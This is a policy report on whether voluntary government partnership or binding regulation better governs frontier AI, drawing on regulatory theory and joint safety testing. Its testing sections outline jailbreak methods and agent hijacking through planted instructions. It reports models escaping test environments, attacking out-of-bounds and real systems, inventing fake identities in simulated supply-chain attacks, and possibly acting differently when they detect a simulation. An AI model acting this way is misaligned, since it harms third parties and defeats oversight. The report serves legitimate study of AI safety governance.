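# Government Partnership or Formal Regulation for Frontier AI: Which Works Better

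## What government partnership and formal regulation mean for frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that build them are called frontier developers. Governments worry that someone could use such a model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and that a model working as an agent, on long tasks with little supervision, could do damage without being told to. AI agents have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

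Governments have two main ways to manage these risks. Government partnership is ongoing, voluntary cooperation between a government and developers. A developer gives officials access to its models, tests them jointly with officials, shares information and negotiates what to do about the results. Either side can end the arrangement. Formal regulation consists of published, legally binding duties that apply to developers whether or not they agree, with a named enforcer and penalties.

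### From informal talks to licensing

Most real arrangements fall between these two descriptions. The loosest are informal talks, such as OpenAI's negotiations with federal agencies in the summer of 2026, before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process very productive, and the White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Such talks don't have to produce any document that outsiders could use to judge either party.

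A signed testing agreement is more definite. The main American example involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates models for national-security risks and is industry's main contact in government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or other outsider evaluates a model before its public release. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do as well as how often it refuses. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed the agreements, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

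Public pledges, or voluntary commitments, are promises to a government that companies have no legal duty to make or keep. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one with President Trump. This White House accord covers internal controls on what models can do, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Compared with a testing agreement, a pledge adds a public text against which anyone can check a company's conduct. The companies that made an earlier set of pledges, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), intended them to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

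A code of practice is a detailed document, drafted with industry and others, that shows one accepted way to meet a broader legal duty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models supplies the detail, such as reporting deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to a person's health. Signing the code is optional, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this arrangement "coregulatory" in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine state, European and industry texts.

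Statutory duties bind developers directly. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework (the developer's own policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks) and to report serious incidents. But a binding law can involve less scrutiny than a voluntary arrangement. SB 53 leaves outside evaluation optional and requires developers only to disclose whether they used it, while CAISI gets unreleased models with their safeguards off, even though it has no power to compel anyone.

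Licensing, the strictest option, would forbid a developer to release a model without permission. No statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union does this for frontier models, though some developers have asked for something close to it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator license both powerful models and the data centres that train them, and that Anthropic wants an agency with power to block a dangerous release. The closest existing arrangement arose from export controls, which the US government used in June 2026 to cut off non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Other developers concluded that they needed to keep officials content. The result resembles de facto licensing, because developers in practice wait for government approval before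 releasing a model, even though no law requires it.

### Why governments face the choice

The companies know far more about the models than anyone else. CSIS points out that only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and capital to work at the frontier. Governments have struggled to hire people who could check these firms' claims, and Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government. In mid-2026, CAISI was running on $15 million a year, but one think tank estimated that it needed $84 million to do the work assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan. Governments therefore depend on developers for the information they need to write rules and to check whether developers follow them.

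Legislatures also move more slowly than the executive branch. Anthropic's Mythos model, released to a restricted group in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Within weeks, an administration committed to deregulation was considering some form of government review before release. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed its lighter successor, SB 53, a year later, which is quick for such a law. Congress had not yet acted on an earlier House task force's AI proposals when House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that they had been "rendered obsolete" by technological advances, Duball reported.

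Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks legislating in the middle of a technological transition is both important and risky. Without rules, companies act in their own interest. But Wheeler (2026) warns in *Governing the AI Transition* that lawmakers tend to imagine the future in terms of what they know today, and that rules made this way inhibit the agility a fast-moving field needs.

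### The case for partnership

A regulator can demand only what it knows to ask for. Under a testing agreement, government evaluators work on the model itself, sometimes before the public knows it exists. They can also test it in classified settings, where officials may bring knowledge of weapons and adversaries that no company has. The developer can then fix the problems they find. Meta rejects review before release but proposes going further than testing agreements in another way, by having companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe. Earlier access matters because most of the decisions that shape a model are made before it is finished.

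Agreements are also quick to make and change. CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit a new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported, and no legislature had to vote. Statutes name the risks they cover in advance. Every US state bill that CSIS compared covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Lawmakers must amend such a list to cover a new hazard that falls outside it, whereas partners can add a test as soon as they think of one.

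Candour is harder to document. The argument is that a company which finds something alarming in its own model has less to lose by telling an evaluator who cannot fine it, and that a legal duty to report gives its lawyers a reason to describe the event as narrowly as they can. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to verify, because it depends on what companies would otherwise have kept to themselves.

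Advocates of partnership can also argue that laws are ineffective unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gives a historical example in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He says Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with just four inspectors. Narayan presents the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as the modern counterpart. Founded in 2023, this government body tests frontier models by agreement with developers and employs over a hundred technical experts.

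The factory example also supports the case for formal regulation, though, since the inspectors of 1833 had a law to enforce and AISI does not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objected that AISI "is not a regulator". Under a voluntary arrangement, the committee warned, a company can still launch a model that officials have never seen, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when government testers disagree with its own view of a model's safety. Companies can easily consent when they and the government see the same danger, but when the two disagree, the company decides what to do.

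### The case for formal regulation

A law binds every developer, so a careful one does not lose customers to less careful rivals. Voluntary promises don't offer this protection. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Equal treatment under law also protects companies from favoritism by officials. Where approval depends on negotiation, a firm on good terms with the government may fare better than a rival with a safer model, and neither can point to a published standard.

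Enforceability matters most when safety is expensive. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, comes from the part of government most used to working quietly with companies. Yet in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, he concludes that voluntary commitments are only a start and that safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

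A further argument, made in a Fortune commentary (2026), is that the public should not have to rely on a company choosing to disclose its model's dangerous behavior. For Wheeler, the issue is whether the rules come from those who wield AI's power or from democratic institutions answerable to the public.

Supporters of regulation also expect law to outlast a change of president or chief executive. This argument holds for statutes, which are harder to repeal, but not for executive orders, which a new president can rescind with a signature. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 (Hoover Institution, 2026). The government's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived in renegotiated form.

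Regulation is also limited by what legislatures can pass. CSIS found that drafts of both SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills were final. A fair comparison has to weigh actual partnerships against laws as enacted.

### Four tests and a missing comparison

This report compares partnership and regulation on four tests: information, compliance, adaptation and accountability. Information is what a government learns about a model's capabilities, how early it learns it, and whether it can check what the developer says. Compliance is whether developers do what they promised or what the law requires, especially when doing so is against their interests. Adaptation is how fast an arrangement changes when the models do. Accountability is whether citizens, courts and legislators can see who decided what, and challenge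 it. An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. For example, officials may learn a great deal from closed testing while the public learns nothing, a complaint that Tech Policy Press published about the American system.

Showing that one approach works better requires comparing how developers behaved under it with what they would have done otherwise. This comparison is rarely possible in AI policy because the same few companies are subject to several arrangements at once. Google, for example, has a testing agreement with CAISI, signed the White House accord, and does business in both California and the EU. If it improves its safety testing, any or none of these could be the cause.

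Rules also copy existing practice. The laws, codes and company policies that CSIS compared developed together, with many of the same experts and firms contributing to each, and the major developers already follow many of the measures. High compliance with a law that writes down current practice therefore reveals little about the law's effect. Pledges are hard to judge too, because a company may keep one to head off legislation, in which case the threat of law is partly responsible. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is little evidence for either approach. The most telling evidence comes from cases where a pledge or rule called for something the developer would rather not have done.

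### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Trump opposes one, and Congress is deadlocked. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government access to models before release, alongside CAISI's agreements and the White House accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name reflects a September order telling agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". Some agencies have yet to follow the order (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but CAISI is now the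 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

California has its own frontier AI law, SB 53, which is in effect despite a December 2025 executive order that seeks to override state AI laws.

The EU has the broadest binding regime, the AI Act. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and enforces the Act's rules on them. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold. The office can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold by designating it a systemic risk. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

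The United Kingdom still relies on AISI and the consent of developers, but its position is shifting. At the Labour Party conference, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). On October 12, the minister told Parliament in a written statement that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

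## When cooperation between a regulator and a firm holds, and when it breaks down

Long before frontier AI existed, governments were choosing between negotiation and binding rules for polluting factories, coal mines and nursing homes. Scholars of regulation have worked out fairly exact conditions under which each approach succeeds. Because they were not writing about AI, their conclusions apply to it only to the extent that the few frontier AI developers resemble the firms they wrote about.

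### When a rule is worth writing

Lawmakers can specify what a law requires before anyone acts, or leave that to be decided afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides later what was reasonable on a particular road. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a matter of cost. Rules cost more to write because someone has to study the problem and fix the details in advance, while standards cost more to apply because firms and officials have to work out what they mean in each case.

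A simplified version of this argument gives a break-even point. Let F be the one-time cost of writing the law, a the cost of applying it to one case, and n the number of cases. A rule then costs F_rule + n × a_rule in total, and a standard costs F_standard + n × a_standard. The totals are equal when n reaches

n* = (F_rule − F_standard) / (a_standard − a_rule).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per case to apply. The break-even number of cases, n*, is (100 − 10)/(5 − 1) = 22.5, so the rule is cheaper only if it covers at least 23 cases before it needs rewriting.

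Frontier AI may never produce that many cases. If five developers each release two major models a year, the government has ten cases a year, and a rule must stay usable for two and a quarter years before it costs no more than case-by-case judgment under a standard. If the technology makes the rule obsolete after one year, the rule will have cost 110 and the standard would have cost 60. The rule costs less when it covers the many organisations that use AI models. If a thousand hospitals, banks and employers each need to know whether a similar use is lawful, the rule costs 1,100 and the standard 5,010.

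This reasoning favours judgment at the frontier and written rules for ordinary users, but it doesn't settle the choice between partnership and regulation. A statute can impose a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and a voluntary agreement can contain exact rules, such as a date for handing over a model. Officials can also make a standard easier to apply by publishing their decisions for later firms to follow. Under confidential testing agreements, each developer learns what officials wanted from it but its rivals don't, so each case still takes a lot of work.

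The break-even formula also leaves out the harm from mistakes. A rule such as a compute threshold may catch a large but safe model and miss a smaller, more dangerous one. Kaplow expected people to follow rules more closely than standards, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires before acting. A developer working under a vague standard may misjudge what it requires, and a court's later correction is little use if the harm is catastrophic. Pre-deployment testing reduces this problem because the judgment comes before release. But with case-by-case decisions, the developer still knows its own costs and the officials don't. A company that says a safeguard would take six months to build may be exaggerating, and an official deciding a single case has few others to compare it with.

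### Why a firm keeps its side of the bargain

Case-by-case judgment depends on whether the firm has reason to be honest. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firm can comply in good faith or evade, and the agency can enforce the law flexibly or to the letter. Each side gains by cheating in any single round, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate.

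Scholz based the example on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, for less money. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz estimated the firm's yearly cost at about $2 million with cooperation and $3 million with the legal battle. The game's other two outcomes are hypothetical. A firm that misled a trusting agency would pay only $1 million, while one that invested in cleaner production and then had to buy the scrubber anyway would pay $4 million. The cooperating firm and agency both feared being cheated. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

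Repetition can overcome this fear. Let T (temptation) be what the firm gets in a round if it evades while the agency trusts it, R (reward) what it gets if both cooperate, and P (punishment) what it gets if it evades and the agency enforces strictly. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The last symbol, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and combines how much the firm discounts the future with the chance that there will be another round. (Scholz writes it as w.)

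A firm that always cooperates receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A firm that evades receives T once. If the agency never trusts it again, it receives P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the difference between the payoffs from getting away with it and from facing strict enforcement. With R = 3 and P = 1, a temptation of 5 requires a δ of at least 0.5, and a temptation of 9 requires at least 0.75. The table gives other illustrative cases.

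| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cheating pays more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cooperation pays less | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Harsher penalty | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.25 |
| No effective penalty | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

This condition assumes an agency that never forgives. Scholz preferred tit for tat, in which the agency punishes an evasion in the next round and returns to cooperation once the firm does. He reasoned that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. But a firm can exploit a forgiving agency by alternating between cheating and complying. The condition for tit for tat therefore also depends on the firm's payoff when it complies and the agency treats it harshly, and it can require a higher δ than the formula above. In the California example, both conditions give a threshold of 0.5. Scholz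 put a typical company's δ at about 0.8, based on a 20 percent cost of capital, so cooperation should have suited all but the most hard-pressed firms.

The last row of the table matters most for AI. Scholz's agency enforced a statute. Cooperation meant accepting a cheaper way to meet the law's goal, and the agency could still enforce the law if the firm cheated. A purely voluntary partnership lacks this fallback, so P depends on what else officials can impose or withhold, such as export permission or government contracts. If a developer is no worse off refusing to cooperate than cooperating, the required δ is 1, and no company that discounts the future at all will cooperate out of self-interest. It may still cooperate out of conviction or concern for its reputation, motives that Scholz's model leaves out.

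### What a race and slow detection change

Commercial competition raises T, the firm's payoff from cheating while the regulator cooperates. A developer that skips a test or withholds an alarming result may release its model months before a rival and win the rival's customers. Competition can also lower R, the firm's payoff when both sides cooperate, because caution is worth less to a company whose competitors aren't cautious. Anthropic gave essentially this reason when it dropped its safety guarantee.

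The effect on δ is less certain. Executives who believe that the next two years will decide who leads the industry have little reason to protect their standing with officials in year five. Scholz expected firms close to bankruptcy to behave this way, and cited earlier research with Syng Rhee in which firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. If that holds for AI, officials should worry more about a developer that is falling behind than about the leader. But the largest technology companies expect to deal with the same governments for decades, and developers release models often. A company whose δ is 0.8 over a year has a δ of about 0.95 over three months. Frequent releases therefore help sustain cooperation, provided officials can discover an evasion before the next one.

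Detection is often slower than that. Scholz treated uncertainty about a firm's conduct as a longer round, because the agency can't respond to an evasion until it knows about it. If discovery takes two years instead of one, a δ of 0.8 falls to 0.64. With yearly detection, the firm would cooperate at a temptation of either 5 or 9, but with the two-year delay it would cooperate at 5 and not at 9. Joint testing can shorten the delay for models that officials receive, but it does much less to reveal test results the company never shared or risky models it uses only internally.

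Better monitoring can even discourage cooperation if it applies only to cooperative firms. In a hypothetical workplace-safety example, Scholz made the agency more effective against compliant firms but not against evasive ones. The δ required for cooperation rose from 0.67 to 0.92, because lighter supervision had been one of the rewards for complying. Voluntary AI testing has the same bias, since a developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off gives officials more to object to than one that refuses. A legal duty to provide access would remove this disadvantage.

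In the same example, Scholz found two effective ways to encourage cooperation. Letting cooperative firms reach the agency's goals at 10 percent lower cost reduced the required δ from 0.67 to 0.23. Making penalties lighter for compliant firms, and lighter under flexible enforcement, reduced it to 0.24. An agency could make both changes, combining the flexibility that advocates of partnership want with the sanctions that advocates of regulation want. However, the figures are invented, and Scholz left testing the model on real agencies to later research.

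Governments can also break the bargain. Scholz describes an agency that uses the resources it saves on cooperative firms to demand more from those same firms, until they face as much scrutiny as they would have faced for evading the rules. A developer that reports a flaw in its model and then loses permission to sell it would likewise conclude that cooperating brings no benefit. The opposite failure is regulatory capture, in which officials value the industry's support so highly that they stay lenient whatever firms do, which gives firms a strong incentive to evade. A company may also stop cooperating well before an election if it expects a new government to abandon the arrangement.

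### The enforcement pyramid

Scholz assumes that firms care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that real managers have more mixed motives, drawing on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies. Even where regulators never prosecuted anyone, managers of profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements, saying that the law required them or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. Treating such people as cheats insults them and teaches them to resist. But managers who put profit first will exploit a regulator that only persuades, and the same manager may be conscientious one month and calculating the next.

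Ayres and Braithwaite therefore also recommend tit for tat, but with many steps between a friendly conversation and the harshest penalty. Their enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion, which should make up most of the regulator's work. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it permanently. The regulator escalates only as far as it has to, and comes back down when the firm complies.

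Persuasion works better under the threat of inspections and fines because the threat removes the profit from stalling. A company that is still negotiating hasn't yet paid for the safeguard under discussion, and it may win concessions by holding out. If delay brings more inspections and then fines, agreeing early becomes cheaper. The threat also reassures firms that would comply anyway. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply if they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures are one official's impression, not a measurement, but they explain how a violation that goes unpunished can do further damage by leading other firms to stop complying.

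Moderate penalties matter as much as the most severe ones. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would find the penalty excessive for most offences. Broadcasters know this, so an extremely severe law can leave them almost unregulated. The United States has a similar gap in how it oversees frontier AI. It has CAISI's voluntary testing and the export controls used in June 2026, but no published series of warnings and fines between them for a developer that withholds a test result. The UK's AISI has no penalties of its own.

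Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries. Its base is self-regulation. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. Above that are detailed government rules, first with discretionary penalties and then with automatic ones. California's SB 53 falls short of enforced self-regulation because it requires developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't require an official to approve them. The White House accord belongs at the base, and by this theory it will work best if the companies believe that a failure would bring legislation. That threat is weak in Washington, but California and the EU may be supplying some of it.

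Several features of frontier AI suit a cooperative start. Ayres and Braithwaite favour persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed regulations to keep up. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulators and found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies in a single industry and the same inspectors regularly met the same firms. CAISI and AISI both work in roughly these conditions. Some of the Australian agencies had enormous powers, including the power to close a business, but almost never used them. That fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others.

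### When the top of the pyramid is out of reach

Some firms may be too important to punish. *Easing Capital, Reviving Risk*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a bank as too big to fail when it is so entangled with markets, payments and political power that the state cannot credibly threaten to let it collapse. A leading AI developer could reach a similar position if hospitals, banks and the military came to depend on its models, or if ministers saw it as a national asset in competition with other countries. The company would then know that the regulator would not impose the harshest penalties, those at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

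Intermediate penalties answer part of this objection. A government that would never close a company can still fine it, delay one release or restrict one product, and customers can keep using the older models. Being firm in one well-chosen case may also be enough for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite expected news of a severe penalty to spread quickly through an industry, as the lesson of the export controls on Anthropic's models did. But a regulator without real powers can easily lose its reputation for toughness. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors, whose fines were tiny, relied on making prosecution sound terrible. Companies with the legal budgets of Google or Microsoft would probably test such a bluff in court.

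A related problem is that credible threats are expensive. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, conceded this about the severe sanctions needed at the top of an enforcement pyramid, and proposed that a weak regulator escalate by bringing in more partners instead of acting alone. In AI, these might be insurers, large customers, foreign regulators and the cloud companies that supply computing power. Cloud companies would be awkward partners, because two of them, Google and Microsoft, also develop frontier AI. CAISI's small budget suggests that rich countries can also have trouble paying for a credible threat.

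A pyramid also offers a regulator much less guidance on finding violations than on responding to them. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, asked what theories of this kind offer regulators who have trouble deploying their staff and detecting breaches. This gap is serious for frontier AI because so much of the evidence is inside the companies. Gradual escalation also assumes that the first offence is survivable. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-maximising firm that the regulator will meet only once, and that some irrational firms can be stopped only by taking away their ability to operate. A release that could cause mass casualties is a worse case of the same problem, since the regulator may have no later chance to respond. For that narrow class of risks, the regulator needs from the start the power to stop a release.

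Officials have a great deal of discretion in moving up and down an enforcement pyramid, and they may use it to favour friends or punish critics. Ayres and Braithwaite want legislators to specify the offences and cap the penalties, and they want firms to keep a right of appeal to independent courts. They also want public interest groups to take part as a third party, because the long, close relationships that make cooperation possible also make corruption easier. Including these groups is hard to reconcile with testing in classified settings.

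## What governments learn by testing models with developers

Governments without statutory powers learn about frontier models mainly by testing them with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and their government partners have described this work in enough detail for readers to follow a test from the first agreement to the decision on release.

### How a joint test works

Agreements with developers set the terms of governments' access to models. CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover assessments before and after release, as well as other research. According to NIST, specialists from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Microsoft made a parallel agreement with AISI. McCann (2026) reports in *The New Standard* that Microsoft and CAISI will develop shared methods and datasets for attacking models, while Microsoft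 and AISI will study dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards against them work.

The developer then gives testers the model and, where cooperation is close, access to much of its safeguards and internal information. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, it received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, the company's internal rules on what counts as misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of models with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations for danger. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking.

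Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company gave government testers a range of model versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them running. Testers could use the unprotected model to learn what a harmful answer looked like, then try to get the same answer past progressively stronger defences. They also saw live scores from the classifiers, separate AI systems that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content.

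Developers give testers information that real attackers don't have, such as classifier scores, because it saves time. Suppose a tester rewords a dangerous request and the classifier's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7. An outsider would see only another refusal, but the tester knows that the change helped and can push further in the same direction.

Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They report what they find, the company fixes it, and the testers attack again. OpenAI and AISI staff met about once a week from May to August 2025, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases.

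The developer then decides whether to release the model, since neither CAISI nor AISI can order it to wait.

### What the 2025 tests found and fixed

CAISI's best-documented discovery was a pair of new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. The team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take remote control of the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

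CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand the product, but the team attacked the released version later. A short test before launch might well have missed the problem they found. OpenAI drew the same lesson, writing that continuing collaboration can yield more than one-off evaluations before deployment do.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, others to better enforcement of existing policies or further training of the classifiers. In several product configurations, AISI had found ways to input or extract malicious content without triggering moderation. By the end of the work, developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have caught and banned the attacker through ordinary monitoring.

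Government testers found similar weaknesses at Anthropic. They got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers, or split them into fragments that each looked harmless. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the architecture of its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would not have stopped related ones. The testers also built an automated system that improves a weak jailbreak step by step until it works.

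These accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise a success, but their partners support the general picture. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It is harder to know how many of the flaws would have been found without these partnerships. Outside firms also took part in testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, which ran to more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

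The 2025 work is strong evidence on the information test, because officials learned things they could not have learned from a published safety framework, and users got safer products within days or months. It is much weaker evidence on compliance, because fixing the safeguards served OpenAI's and Anthropic's own interests. Neither company describes a case in which a government finding delayed or stopped a release.

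### Testing GPT-6 Astra

Testers have since shifted from studying what people can make a model do to studying what it does unprompted. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people's systems depend on. Its instructions were only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but it attacked out-of-bounds targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

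These percentages don't predict how often the public version will misbehave. AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the computer systems under attack, so no real system was at risk. It also turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, to measure what the model attempts without them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. The comparison between the two models is more useful than either number. The rate rose more than fourfold from one model to its successor, a warning that neither a compute threshold nor a published safety framework would have provided.

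The episode also counts against the fear that government testers will go easy on their partners, since AISI published a finding that embarrassed OpenAI. But the public learned of the finding late. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) mentioned Astra's release on September 9, and AISI didn't publish its results until September 28.

AISI had reason to simulate everything. During its cyber testing in July, it documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a series of cases in which models under test targeted real outside systems (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). A government that asks for models with their safeguards off also becomes responsible for containing them. On October 1, AISI described the security changes it had made to its evaluations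 and the work that remained.

In its latest results, announced on December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated corporate network. The designers had reviewed the network's security and planted no way in, so the models had to find a path the designers did not know about. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, as in the September test, so the results reflect raw ability. This is the relevant condition for officials responsible for national defences, because it approximates what an attacker could do with a stolen model or a reliable jailbreak.

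### Time, money and independence

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can withdraw access, offer a less capable version, or submit a model so late that testers have little time to test it. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August, whereas the June 2026 executive order envisages a maximum of 30 days before release. Testers need time because complicated attacks take a while to build. CAISI would have dismissed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent as harmless if it had stopped at its first analysis.

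Money is the tightest limit in the United States. CAISI's $15 million budget was already less than a fifth of the estimated need reported by Axios. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press later reported a lower allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, AISI. That ratio implies that AISI has roughly $80 million, close to CAISI's estimated need. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in.

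CAISI's findings have become harder to see. In June, Gizmodo, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported doubts about whether CAISI could keep publishing its evaluations. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles, publish the data and then set national standards. AISI still publishes, which suggests that the American government is choosing secrecy and that working with developers doesn't require it.

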